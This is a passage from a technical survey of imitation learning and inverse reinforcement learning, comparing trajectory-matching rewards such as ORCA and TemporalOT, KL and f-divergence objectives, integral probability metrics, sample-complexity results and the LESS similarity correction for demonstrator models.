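Huey and colleagues tested ORCA on ten Meta-world tasks with a single video for each. To disrupt the timing, they left the first fifth of the video at its original speed and sped up the rest by a factor of five to ten. They measured the share of each episode the robot spent in a successful state and divided it by the demonstrator's share. A robot that finished sooner than the demonstrator could therefore score above 1.

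They also had a simulated humanoid move its arms into four poses. Each demonstration consisted of ten frames interpolated between the starting pose and the final one. The humanoid could not keep pace with them without losing its balance. Its score was the number of time steps, out of 120, that it spent upright with its arms in the right position.

| Reward | Meta-world, mistimed | Meta-world, well-timed | Humanoid |
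|---|---|---|---|
| DTW | 0.01 | 0.21 | 5.1 |
| Optimal transport | 0.04 | 0.47 | 14.7 |
| TemporalOT | 0.11 | 0.43 | 6.6 |
| Threshold rule | 0.16 | 0.26 | 10.4 |
| ORCA without pretraining | 0.49 | 0.33 | 62.7 |
| ORCA | 0.50 | 0.57 | 43.3 |

The threshold rule is a simple hand-written reward that counts how many demonstrated frames the robot has reached in order, moving to the next frame once the robot is close enough to the current one. On mistimed demonstrations it outperformed all three distance-based rewards, which suggests that tracking progress matters more here than the details of the matching. ORCA did much better still, averaging 0.50, but its scores varied widely between tasks, from 1.25 on pushing a bottle with a stick to 0.04 or less on three others.

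The humanoid result is strong, but the improvement is smaller than the headline figure. Huey and colleagues report a 6.6-fold improvement over the best frame-matching method, which they take to be TemporalOT. In their full results, plain optimal transport scored more than twice as high as TemporalOT, so the improvement over the best method is about threefold, or just over fourfold without pretraining. All the humanoids also received a hand-written reward for staying upright, so they did not learn from the demonstration alone.

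Pretraining here means spending the first half of training on TemporalOT rewards and the second half on ORCA. Huey and colleagues added it because a robot trained on ORCA alone could skip part of the demonstration and still earn partial credit. In the stick task, the arm started close enough to the stick to earn some credit for the early frames, so it went straight to the bottle and pushed it without the stick. TemporalOT encourages the robot to spend equal time on every part of the demonstration, so pretraining taught it to attempt them all.

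Whether pretraining helps ORCA depends on the demonstrations' timing. When they were well timed, pretraining raised ORCA's average from 0.33 to 0.57, and without it ORCA did worse than plain optimal transport. When they were mistimed, pretraining made almost no difference. On the humanoid, where TemporalOT failed, pretraining wasted half of the training, and the score on one pose dropped from 73 to 9. Someone using ORCA would therefore have to judge beforehand how well the demonstration's timing suits the robot.

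### When a simpler rule is enough

Dong and colleagues asked how much of this machinery is necessary. They compared optimal transport, TemporalOT, Min-Dist and Seg-Match on 32 benchmarks, 23 of them offline. For each offline dataset, they took the run with the highest true return as the demonstration, removed all the rewards, and relabelled the data with each rule. They then trained policies with several learning algorithms to check whether the results depended on the algorithm.

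The table gives average scores for nine offline locomotion datasets and nine online Meta-world tasks. In the offline rows, 100 is roughly expert level, and the online row gives success rates in percent. IQL, ReBRAC, TD3+BC and DrQ-v2 are the learning algorithms.

| Learner | True reward | Optimal transport | TemporalOT | Seg-Match | Min-Dist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IQL, offline | 78.8 | 73.5 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 75.5 |
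| ReBRAC, offline, tuned | 88.5 | 83.6 | 84.3 | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| ReBRAC, offline, default settings | 88.5 | 81.0 | 81.3 | 75.6 | 83.2 |
| TD3+BC, offline | 75.9 | 70.1 | 71.9 | 66.6 | 66.9 |
| DrQ-v2, online | 20.8 | 43.5 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 0 |

With IQL, Seg-Match did as well as the true reward. With ReBRAC, a stronger learner, all four rules scored within a point of one another after tuning, and all fell about four points short of the true reward. So whether distance-based rewards match the true reward depends partly on the learner. Tuning also made a large difference on one dataset, where it raised Seg-Match's score from 2 with ReBRAC's default settings to 44. But Dong and colleagues chose the best settings by final score, which depends on the true reward, so someone with only demonstrations could not do the same.

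Min-Dist also did slightly better than the others on six offline maze datasets with IQL, averaging 67 against 64 for each of the other rules. It works offline because the learner penalises policies that depart from the behaviour in the data. If the data contain few runs that loiter at the start, the learner has little opportunity to discover that loitering earns full reward. Dong and colleagues give a bound on how much could be gained by using optimal transport instead:

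J(π_OT) − J(π_min) ≤ [ E_data(ρΔ) − E_min(ρΔ) − α Div(π_min, π_data) ] / (1 − γ) + sampling error

Here Δ is the average optimal transport reward for a state and action minus its Min-Dist reward, and ρ is the proportion of labels on which the two rules disagree. The first average is over the behaviour in the data and the second is over that of the Min-Dist policy. The Div term measures how far that policy departs from the data, and α is the strength of the penalty for that departure. Dong and colleagues argue that the bound tends to be small when the data are very poor or close to expert level. However, J is the return under the optimal transport reward, so the theorem is about how closely a policy follows the demonstration, not whether it completes the task.

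When Dong and colleagues increased the number of demonstrations from 1 to 20, again with IQL, scores fell for the simple rules, Min-Dist and optimal transport, but held up for Seg-Match and TemporalOT. A state can be close to a frame in one demonstration even if that frame belongs to a different stage of the task. Labelling each run against its most favourable demonstration probably makes this worse, since a poor run has 20 chances to score well.

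Online, Min-Dist had a success rate of zero on every task. The agent begins in a demonstrated state, where the reward is at its maximum, so it has no reason to leave. Optimal transport also ignores order, but it reached 43.5%, only 6.5 points below TemporalOT. This result doesn't fully support Dong and colleagues' conclusion that the agent learns little or nothing without temporal constraints. Unlike Min-Dist, optimal transport requires every demonstrated frame to be used equally, so a robot that never moves can match only a small part of the demonstration. Covering the whole demonstration seems to account for most of TemporalOT's improvement over Min-Dist, and order for the rest.

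### Similar speeds and similar sequences

The two studies' results for TemporalOT appear to conflict, since it had the highest online average in one and nearly failed in the other. The main difference between the studies is in the demonstrations. Dong and colleagues assume that the agent and the demonstrator move at similar speeds, and their Meta-world runs all have the same length as the demonstrations. TemporalOT and Seg-Match can then use elapsed time to determine which part of the task the robot should be doing. Huey and colleagues removed this match between elapsed time and progress through the task, and TemporalOT fell from 0.43 to 0.11.

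A constant difference in speed lowers success less than an uneven one. When Fu and colleagues kept only every second, third or fourth frame of a basketball demonstration, TemporalOT's success rate fell from 94% to 92%, 77% and 44% respectively. They attribute much of the decline to the loss of important frames. Huey and colleagues used a version of TemporalOT that stretches the window to fit the lengths of the two trajectories, which allowed for a demonstrator who was faster throughout, but not for one who accelerated partway. Their scoring also penalised slow robots. One TemporalOT robot spent so long on each part of the movement that it ran out of time before opening the door.

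Even with good timing, the benefit of the window is uncertain. It improved results by 26 percentage points in Fu and colleagues' tests and by 6.5 in Dong and colleagues' tests, while Huey and colleagues found a small disadvantage, within the margin of error. The results may differ partly because Huey and colleagues gave plain optimal transport the same smoothed distances as TemporalOT, so only the window differed.

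Neither study shows which rule is best overall, because Dong and colleagues did not test ORCA or mistimed demonstrations, and Huey and colleagues did not test Min-Dist, Seg-Match or offline learning. For a robot that learns from recordings of an identical robot, Seg-Match takes little computation and works about as well as anything more elaborate. If the robot learns from a video of a person, who will pause and hurry in different places, the evidence favours ORCA.

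Some recent methods avoid the problem by learning what progress looks like instead of measuring the distance to a particular frame. In *Rank-Then-Act*, Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026) train a vision-language model to put shuffled frames from expert videos back in order. The model then ranks the agent's last 15 frames by apparent progress, and the reward is the correlation between that ranking and the order in which the frames occurred. The reward depends on the direction of change, not its speed. They did not compare the method with ORCA. *TimeRewarder* (2025) trains a network to predict the progress between two video frames. In one variant, the network gives each frame a progress score, and the reward for a step is the increase in that score, so standing still gives no reward.

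### Whether this counts as a recovered reward function

Huey and colleagues describe their method as inverse reinforcement learning, while Fu and colleagues call theirs a proxy reward. The distinction matters because a reward function, as IRL defines it, assigns a fixed number to each state and action. Most of the rewards in this section need more information than that:

| Rule | What the reward for one step depends on |
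|---|---|
| Min-Dist | the current state |
| Seg-Match | the current state, the time step and the length of the run |
| ORCA | the current state and all earlier ones |
| Optimal transport and TemporalOT | the whole run, including later states |

ORCA could become an ordinary reward function if the agent's state included the current values of C(t, j), since the recursion can update them from each new observation. Huey and colleagues used a simpler approximation, giving the agent the fraction of the episode that had passed. Adding information about the past to the state is not enough for optimal transport, because its reward also depends on the future. Zhu and colleagues describe a greedy variant that matches each step, as it occurs, to the nearest unused part of the demonstration. Its reward depends only on the past, but its matching may not have the smallest total distance.

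If the goal is only to reproduce behaviour, the signal may not need to be a true reward function. In *Data-driven simulator of multi-animal behavior with unknown dynamics*, Fujii, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025) combined a distance-based reward with a reward for reaching a target to simulate flies, newts and silkmoths. They judged the simulations partly by their DTW distance from real tracks. The two rewards can conflict. In a test with artificial predators, the simulated chasers nearly always caught their prey but took much shorter paths than the ones they were meant to imitate.

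The difference matters more to someone who wants to know what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. None of these rules infers which features of the demonstration mattered, because the researcher decides that in advance by choosing d and the weights. If a demonstrated state is unreachable in a new environment, the reward doesn't indicate what else would serve the same purpose. Huey and colleagues acknowledge that an ORCA policy fails when the demonstration includes a frame the robot can never match. Of these rules, only Min-Dist is a reward function of the state alone, and a robot trained online on it never completed a task.

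## Comparing whole distributions of behaviour

The distances in the previous two sections compare one run with one demonstration, which suits a demonstrator who always does the same thing. But if a demonstrator passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, closeness to any single run captures only one of the two routes. The alternative is to compare how often the demonstrator and the learner do each thing over many runs.

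### Forward and reverse KL

Suppose a demonstrator passes an obstacle on the left in 49% of runs, passes it on the right in 49%, and hits it in the remaining 2%. An "even" learner does each of these in a third of its runs. A "one-sided" learner passes on the left in 96% of its runs, passes on the right in 2%, and hits the obstacle in 2%.

The usual measures build on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions p and q over the same outcomes x,

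KL(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) log( p(x) / q(x) )

This is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, but swapping p and q changes its value. With p for the demonstrator and q for the learner, KL(p‖q) is the forward KL and KL(q‖p) is the reverse KL. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m)

| | Left | Obstacle | Right | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS |
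|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Even learner | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| One-sided learner | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 | 0.17 |

The forward KL averages over the demonstrator's runs, so it is large when the learner rarely does something the demonstrator often does. For the one-sided learner, the right-hand route alone contributes 0.49 × log(0.49/0.02) = 1.57. The reverse KL averages over the learner's runs, so it is large when the learner often does something the demonstrator rarely does. For the even learner, the obstacle contributes 0.33 × log(0.33/0.02) = 0.94. The even learner is closer by the forward KL and the JS divergence, while the one-sided learner is closer by the reverse KL.

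Which learner is better depends on the task. The even learner crashes in a third of its runs, while the one-sided learner crashes no more often than the demonstrator. But the one-sided learner would be worse at photographing both sides of the obstacle, because it would hardly ever photograph the right side.

The choice of measure matters only when the learner can't copy the demonstrator exactly, because an exact copy would bring every measure to zero. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racing car whose policy draws its steering from a bell curve of fixed width. If some drivers swerve left around an obstacle and others swerve right, minimising the forward KL centres the curve's single peak between them and steers the car at the obstacle. Researchers call the forward KL mode-covering because it tends to spread across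 all the peaks, or modes, of the demonstrator's distribution, and call the reverse KL mode-seeking because it tends to settle on one.

Ke and colleagues confirmed the pattern by checking every available policy in two tiny environments, one with three actions and one with nine grid squares. In both, the policy with the lowest reverse KL followed one of the demonstrated options, while the policies with the lowest forward KL and JS divergence fell between them. They also trained policies for six simulated bodies. Reverse KL led to higher returns than JS divergence on three of the bodies and similar returns on the other three. The results on simulated bodies are weak evidence about imitation, because the researchers had to mix some of the true reward into the training signal and the demonstrations showed only one way of moving.

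### Which algorithms minimise which divergence

All three measures belong to the family of f-divergences, which have the form

D_f(p‖q) = Σₓ q(x) f( p(x) / q(x) )

for a convex function f with f(1) = 0. Setting f(u) = u log u gives the forward KL, and f(u) = −log u gives the reverse KL.

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, used this form to build f-MAX, an algorithm that can minimise most f-divergences between two occupancy measures (scaled to sum to 1). The algorithm has only samples of each occupancy measure, not the measures themselves, so it relies on a standard identity that turns the divergence into a maximisation over functions c:

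D_f(ρ_E‖ρ_π) = max over c of { E_demonstrator[ c(s, a) ] − E_policy[ f\*(c(s, a)) ] }

where f\*(t) = max over u of { ut − f(u) }

Samples are enough to estimate both averages. f-MAX alternates between training a network c to increase the expression in braces and training the policy with f\*(c) as its reward. For the reverse KL, the reward at the best c is, apart from a constant,

log( ρ_E(s, a) / ρ_π(s, a) )

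In the three-route example, the even learner would receive a reward of 0.39 for either side and −2.81 for the obstacle. Once it matched the demonstrator, its reward would be 0 for every route.

Several existing methods fit the same framework. The simplest, behavioural cloning, uses supervised learning to predict the demonstrator's action in each state.

| Method | Divergence | Distributions compared |
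|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | forward KL | actions, in the demonstrator's states |
| Maximum-entropy IRL (Ziebart and colleagues) | forward KL | trajectories |
| Generative adversarial imitation (Ho and Ermon) | JS | states with actions |
| f-MAX with f(u) = −log u | reverse KL | states with actions |

Ke and colleagues show that behavioural cloning also minimises the forward KL between trajectory distributions, because the learner and demonstrator share the same dynamics, which cancel out. It therefore has the same objective as maximum-entropy IRL but searches over policies instead of rewards.

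Researchers disagree about what adversarial IRL (AIRL), whose classifier contains a reward function, minimises. Ghasemipour and colleagues argue that it minimises the reverse KL. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020), in *f-IRL*, object that this argument assumes an ordinary classifier. With AIRL's own classifier, the same argument would make the supposed reward depend on the current policy. Using a different argument, Arenz and Neumann (2020), in *Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods*, show that AIRL repeatedly minimises an upper bound on the reverse KL. They also find that AIRL's original justification, as a form of maximum likelihood, holds only once the policy matches the demonstrations perfectly.

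Ghasemipour and colleagues used the framework to investigate why adversarial methods do so much better than behavioural cloning when demonstrations are scarce. The adversarial methods match states as well as actions, but they also use different divergences. To separate these explanations, the team created FAIRL, which minimises the forward KL over states with actions. They compared it with the reverse-KL version of f-MAX, which they called AIRL, on four simulated bodies. These are the average returns with four demonstrations:

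| Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
| Reverse KL | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| FAIRL (forward KL) | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |

FAIRL uses the same direction of KL as behavioural cloning and does far better, so direction cannot explain the difference. Ghasemipour and colleagues concluded that the improvement comes from matching the demonstrator's states. However, both adversarial methods also trained by interacting with the environment, and behavioural cloning did not, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of state matching from that of interaction. The experiment also does not show which direction of KL is better, because the demonstrations again came from experts with one way of moving.

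FAIRL's training signal can also be very different from the demonstrator's goals. Its reward is −h eʰ, where h is the logarithm of the ratio above. For the even learner, this is −0.57 for either side and +0.17 for the obstacle. Interpreting these values as preferences would wrongly suggest that the demonstrator liked crashing. Their average over the learner's runs is −0.32, exactly the negative of the forward KL.

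### Matching states without actions

Videos and position records usually show where a demonstrator went but not which actions they chose. f-MAX can still compare the state occupancies, ρ_E(s) and ρ_π(s), but this is a weaker test. For example, a robot that starts in a random room and walks round a ring of three rooms spends a third of its time in each, whether it goes clockwise or anticlockwise, so every divergence between the two state occupancies is zero. Including the actions would distinguish the two directions. For this reason, Ghasemipour and colleagues do not count state matching as imitation learning.

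Comparing distributions of state-action pairs also discards information that whole trajectories contain. Ke and colleagues prove that an f-divergence between average state-action distributions is never larger than the same divergence between trajectory distributions. A low state-action divergence may therefore miss differences in how states and actions combine over a trajectory. Researchers accept this loss because the number of possible trajectories grows exponentially with their length, which makes their distribution very hard to estimate.

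An advantage of matching states is that the target need not come from a demonstrator. Ghasemipour and colleagues made some targets by hand. One simulated arm learned to trace a sine wave on an imaginary cylinder. Another learned to push an object, guided by lines and points from a short script. It did not push the object nearly as well as an ordinary learner can with the task's true reward.

### How f-IRL obtains a reward from the gradient

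The reward in f-MAX changes with the policy and becomes flat when training succeeds, so it is not useful for training a new policy. Ni and colleagues designed f-IRL to learn a reward that can be reused. It trains a single reward network r_θ(s) to reduce the divergence between the demonstrator's state occupancy and that of the policy trained on r_θ.

This requires knowing how the policy's occupancy would respond to a small change in the reward. For a maximum-entropy policy with temperature α (higher values mean more random behaviour) and runs of T steps, they derive

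∇D_f(ρ_E‖ρ_θ) = (1/αT) Cov( Σₜ h_f(ρ_E(sₜ)/ρ_θ(sₜ)), Σₜ ∇r_θ(sₜ) )

where h_f(u) = f(u) − u f′(u)

The covariance is over the policy's trajectories. For the forward KL, h_f(u) is −u, and for the reverse KL it is 1 − log u. Both decrease as u rises, so the first sum is low for a trajectory through states that the demonstrator visits more often than the policy does. Gradient descent raises the reward of such trajectories.

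Suppose each of the three routes has its own reward, starting at 0, and α = 1. Because the rewards are equal, the policy starts as the even learner. Gradient descent on the forward KL changes each route's reward in proportion to the demonstrator's probability minus the learner's, as in maximum-entropy IRL. A step of size one changes the rewards by +0.16, −0.31 and +0.16. A step of the same size on the reverse KL changes them by +0.36, −0.71 and +0.36. With suitably small steps, repeating either update brings the learner to match the demonstrator, and the reward for either side is then log(0.49/0.02) = 3.2 higher than the reward for the obstacle. These rewards stay fixed, and a new policy trained on them would again reproduce the demonstrator's probabilities.

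The starting point affects how quickly this happens. For the one-sided learner, a forward-KL step raises the reward for going right by 0.47, but a reverse-KL step raises it by only 0.08. The reverse-KL step is small because the learner seldom goes right, and the logarithm limits the influence of the few runs that do. A learner trained with the reverse KL can therefore stay on one side for much longer.

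Ni and colleagues compared f-IRL with earlier methods on four simulated bodies, using a single demonstration. The table gives each policy's true return as a fraction of the expert's. The last two rows show the results of retraining from scratch, with the f-IRL row averaged over three divergences.

| Method | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
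| f-MAX, reverse KL | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| f-IRL, forward KL | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL, retrained | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| f-IRL, retrained | 0.93 | 0.88 | 1.02 | 0.82 |

f-IRL clearly outperformed maximum-entropy IRL only on Ant, and most of that lead disappeared after retraining. This suggests that maximum-entropy IRL had learned a good reward for Ant but had not yet trained a good policy on it. The experiment supports learning a fixed reward more than it supports any particular divergence.

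They also tested reward transfer by disabling and shrinking two of the ant's legs. A policy copied from the original ant had a return of −30. New policies trained on the f-IRL and maximum-entropy rewards reached 141 and 146, while one trained on the true reward reached 316. The learned rewards still described the task well enough for the ant to move forward, but it obtained less than half the return it reached with the true reward.

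### Integral probability metrics and the true reward

A divergence of 0.32 doesn't indicate how much return the learner loses. Integral probability metrics (IPMs) have a more direct connection to return. An IPM takes a class G of test functions and finds the largest gap between their averages under the two distributions:

IPM(p, q) = max over g in G of | E_p[g(x)] − E_q[g(x)] |

If G contains every function with values between −1 and 1, the distance from the demonstrator is 0.63 for the even learner and 0.94 for the one-sided learner. If G contains only the function that is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, the distance is 0.31 for the even learner and 0 for the one-sided learner.

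Feature matching also uses an IPM. If G contains every weighted sum of features whose weight vector has length at most 1, the largest gap is ‖μ_E − μ(π)‖, the distance in Abbeel and Ng's bound. The distance of 0.32 between the commuting driver and the imitator is therefore a value of this IPM.

*Of Moments and Matching* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) uses IPMs to bound the imitation gap, which is the demonstrator's true return minus the learner's. The IPM is the largest gap in average value over all functions in G, so if G contains the true reward, the gap in average reward cannot exceed the IPM. A learner that keeps every gap below ε per step loses at most εT over T steps. If the true reward is outside G but within δ of some member everywhere, the loss can grow by up to 2δT.

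The guarantee can fail completely when G is too small. Suppose the true reward is 1 for each photograph taken from the right. The one-sided learner matches the demonstrator on collisions but averages a reward of 0.02, compared with 0.49 for the demonstrator. Enlarging G extends the guarantee to more possible rewards, but it also gives the learner more to match.

Swamy and colleagues also consider test functions that represent action values. An action value, Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. Their bounds, ignoring constants, are:

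| What G must contain | What training requires | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| The true reward | running the learner | εT |
| The learner's action values under the true reward | recorded demonstrations only | εT² |
| The demonstrator's action values under the true reward | running the learner and asking the demonstrator what to do | εHT |

H is an upper bound on the return lost from one wrong action if the demonstrator then takes over. It is small when mistakes are easy to correct.

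The difference between εT and εT² comes from mistakes that lead to unfamiliar states. Suppose ε is 0.001 and one wrong action at the start of a 100-step run sends a robot off a cliff, where it loses 1 unit of reward on every remaining step. If the learner matches rewards, every step at the bottom counts as error, so it can fall in only about one run in 1,000, for an average loss of 0.1. Behavioural cloning matches only actions in the demonstrator's states, so a fall counts as one mistake in 100 steps. It can fall in one run in ten and still have an average error of 0.001 per step, but its average loss is 10.

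The stronger guarantee requires more computation. With three actions and ten steps, a learner that matches rewards may have to search 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible runs, whereas matching actions in a given set of states involves only 3 × 10 = 30 options.

### How quickly the errors shrink with more data

Even a good measure can be misleading when there are only a few demonstrations. Ten runs by the three-route demonstrator have an 82% chance of including no collisions. If they include none, the reverse KL computed from them is infinite for any learner that ever hits the obstacle. An IPM with bounded test functions is much less sensitive to such gaps, but it still has sampling error.

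*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises known results on how many demonstrations are needed. If the demonstrator's choices are partly random and the class of policies is general, reducing the imitation gap to ε can take a number of demonstrations proportional to 1/ε². Shrinking the gap to a tenth of its size then takes 100 times as many. For a deterministic demonstrator, the number is proportional to 1/ε, so the same reduction takes ten times as many. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) covers the cases in between with bounds that depend on the variance of the return.

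Zhou and colleagues prove a faster rate for an adversarial method that penalises large rewards and departures from a reference policy. With N demonstrations and K practice runs, the error in the penalised objective shrinks in proportion to 1/N + 1/K, even for a demonstrator who acts partly at random. The penalties make the objective easier to estimate but also change what the learner optimises, so the slower worst-case rate still applies to the imitation gap.

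*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) shows that the forward KL between trajectory distributions and the squared error in the reward weights both shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Earlier guarantees for IRL were of order 1/√n. Halving the error in the weights themselves still takes four times as many demonstrations, because the 1/n rate is for the squared error.

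The theorem assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, that the learner can compute maximum-entropy policies in the environment, and that the demonstrations are independent runs of one policy. If no reward in the class explains the demonstrator, the KL divergence approaches the smallest value the class allows instead of zero. When the model is correct and the dynamics are deterministic, no method can improve on the 1/n rate for the squared error. Behavioural cloning can achieve the same rate for the trajectory divergence if the policy has a similarly simple form, so IRL is better mainly when the reward is easier to describe than the policy.

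The theorem also assumes that different weights produce different behaviour, which is false for the commuting driver. The driver's trips reveal only the weight on time minus three times the weight on turns, which is about 1.4.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that their analysis still works if it ignores differences between weights that don't affect behaviour. For the driver, 100 trips would determine the combination to within about 0.25, with an expected KL of about 0.005. With 10,000 trips, those figures fall to 0.025 and 0.00005.

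## Allowing for similar alternatives when reading a demonstration

The measures in earlier sections compare one behaviour with another. Similarity also matters when modelling how the demonstrator chose. We infer someone's goals from their route by considering the other routes they could have taken, and inferences based on the Boltzmann model can be wrong when many of those routes are alike.

### The duplicates problem

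Suppose a person can walk round an obstacle on the left or the right, and both routes are equally good. The Boltzmann-rational model predicts that they will take each with probability 0.5. Adding two near-copies of the right-hand route gives four routes with the same return, so the model assigns each a probability of 0.25. This halves the predicted chance of going left, although neither the left-hand route nor the person's preferences have changed. *LESS is More* (Bobu, Scobee and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to introduce what choice theorists call the duplicates problem.

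In IRL, the error carries over into the inferred reward. If the person goes left half the time and there are three routes on the right, the model can match this behaviour only by making the left-hand return log 3 = 1.10 higher than each of the others, which implies a preference that the person doesn't have.

Duplicates also change how much an observer infers from a single demonstration. Suppose an observer starts with two equally likely rewards. One gives 1 for passing on the left and 0 for passing on the right, and the other does the opposite. With one route on each side, seeing one walk raises the probability of the matching reward from 0.5 to 0.73. With three routes on the right, a walk on the left raises it to 0.81, but a walk on the right raises it only to 0.63. Bobu and colleagues call the first error over-learning and the second under-learning.

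The cause is independence of irrelevant alternatives. In the Boltzmann model, the ratio of two options' probabilities is the exponential of the difference in their returns, so adding other options doesn't change it. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with guesses at someone's favourite pet. If half of people prefer dogs and half prefer cats, "dog" and "cat" should each have probability 1/2. If "feline" is added, it should share the cat-lovers' half with "cat", but the model gives all three words 1/3.

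Xu and colleagues showed that this can reverse a learned reward. They trained a reward model on choices among four chatbot answers, a usually concise one from GPT-3.5 and three usually more informative ones from GPT-4. Even when a large majority preferred the GPT-4 answers, the learned reward scored the GPT-3.5 answers higher. If 70% of people prefer informative answers but split evenly among the three, each gets about 23% of the choices, while the concise answer gets 30%.

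The problem is hard to avoid with physical movement because possible trajectories form a continuum. A path through open space has many similar alternatives, while a path through a narrow gap between two obstacles has few.

### Dividing each trajectory's weight by its similarity to the others

Bobu and colleagues' model, LESS ("Limiting Errors due to Similar Selections"), builds on a rule from economics in which a person first chooses an attribute and then an option with that attribute. The walker might first decide to go right and then pick one of the right-hand routes.

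To apply this rule to trajectories, they use the trajectory's features f(τ) as the attribute. Let R(τ) be the return and N(τ) the number of available trajectories with exactly the same features as τ, including τ itself. Then

P(τ) = exp(R(τ)) / Σ exp(R) × 1/N(τ)

where the sum includes each distinct set of features once. If the three right-hand routes have identical features and the left-hand route has different ones, left has probability 1/2 and each right-hand route has 1/6.

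Trajectories in a continuous space rarely have exactly the same features, so LESS replaces the count N(τ) with a total similarity D(τ):

P(τ) ∝ exp(R(τ)) / D(τ), where D(τ) = Σ_τ′ s(τ, τ′)

D(τ) measures how densely the alternatives are packed around τ. For the observer choosing between two rewards, dividing by D(τ) restores the probability of the matching reward to 0.73, whether the walk is on the left or the right. This assumes that the right-hand routes count as fully similar to one another and not at all similar to the left-hand route.

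The similarity function is a bell curve, or Gaussian kernel, in the distance between features:

s(τ, τ′) = (1 / σ√(2π)) exp( −‖f(τ) − f(τ′)‖² / 2σ² )

The bandwidth σ determines how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. Suppose the only feature is sideways position, with the left-hand route at 0 and the right-hand routes at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. If all the returns are equal, LESS gives these probabilities of going left:

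| Bandwidth σ | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of left | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

All four routes have about the same density when the bandwidth is so small that each route is similar only to itself, or so large that every route is similar to every other. LESS then gives the same answer as the Boltzmann model. The correction works only when the bandwidth is larger than the gaps between the copies and smaller than the gap between the two groups.

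### Testing the model on people's choices

Bobu and colleagues recruited 80 people online and asked them to choose a route across a small grid with an obstacle in the middle. They excluded three who failed an attention check. The control group saw one good route on each side, and 47.5% chose the left. The other group, of 37 people, saw two more routes on the right, each with the same length and number of turns as the first.

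In this second group, the proportion choosing left was 0.41. From the control group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicted 0.23 and LESS predicted 0.475. The result differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right-hand routes over the other two.

This is modest support for LESS. With 37 people, the 95% confidence interval for the proportion going left is about 0.26 to 0.57. The significance test also treats the control group's 47.5% as exact, although it comes from only 40 people, 19 of whom went left. Allowing for chance variation in both groups raises the p-value for the Boltzmann model from about 0.01 to about 0.08.

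The study also did not test the kernel. To calculate the LESS prediction, Bobu and colleagues assumed a density of 1 for the left-hand route and 3 for each right-hand route. Any model in which people first choose a side and then a route would also have predicted 0.475. The result therefore suggests that people group similar routes, but it doesn't show that they do so according to a Gaussian kernel, or that they would do the same with hundreds of overlapping movements.

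### Inferring rewards with LESS

The next experiment tested inference in simulation, where the true reward was known. A robot had to learn whether to stay close to or far from two objects. Bobu and colleagues generated 1,200 sets of demonstrations from each of the LESS and Boltzmann models, and inferred the reward from every set using both models. Inference gave the true reward a higher probability when it used the model that had generated the demonstrations. This confirms that the correct model of the demonstrator helps inference, but the case for using LESS with people still depends on the grid study.

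In tests with a real robot arm, 12 people gave demonstrations by guiding the arm by hand as it carried a coffee mug. Depending on the task, they had to keep the mug close to the table, away from a laptop or away from their own body. The set of possible arm movements is too large to list, so the researchers drew random samples of 10 to 1,000 alternatives. They drew ten samples of each size and measured how much the inferred probabilities of different rewards varied between samples of the same size.

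On the laptop task, LESS gave significantly more consistent results with 10, 30 or 100 alternatives, but the models did not differ with 300 or 1,000. LESS had a similar advantage on the table task. On the third task, the models differed significantly only with 1,000 alternatives.

When the researchers pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. Bobu and colleagues attribute this to over-learning. Among 12 demonstrations, a few are likely to lie in sparse regions, and these dominate the Boltzmann inference whichever alternatives are sampled. Greater consistency does not imply greater accuracy, since a method that ignored the demonstrations would give the same answer every time. The true reward in the arm tests was unknown, so they cannot be used to tell which model was more accurate.

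Weighting the alternatives also doesn't help if the demonstrator could not have chosen them. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) describe a person who steers a robot arm with a joystick and cannot avoid spilling most of a cup of coffee. If the robot assumes that the person could have kept the cup upright, it concludes that they wanted to spill the coffee. Their method instead compares each demonstration only with similar or simpler movements, such as noisier versions or ones that need fewer joystick commands. Most of these spill more, so the robot infers that the person was trying to keep the cup upright.

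They prove that, for a perfectly rational demonstrator, including too many alternatives can make the robot certain of the wrong reward, while including too few at worst means it learns nothing. In a study with ten students and three tasks, their method had lower regret than one that counted every possible movement as an alternative.

### Later tests of similarity weighting

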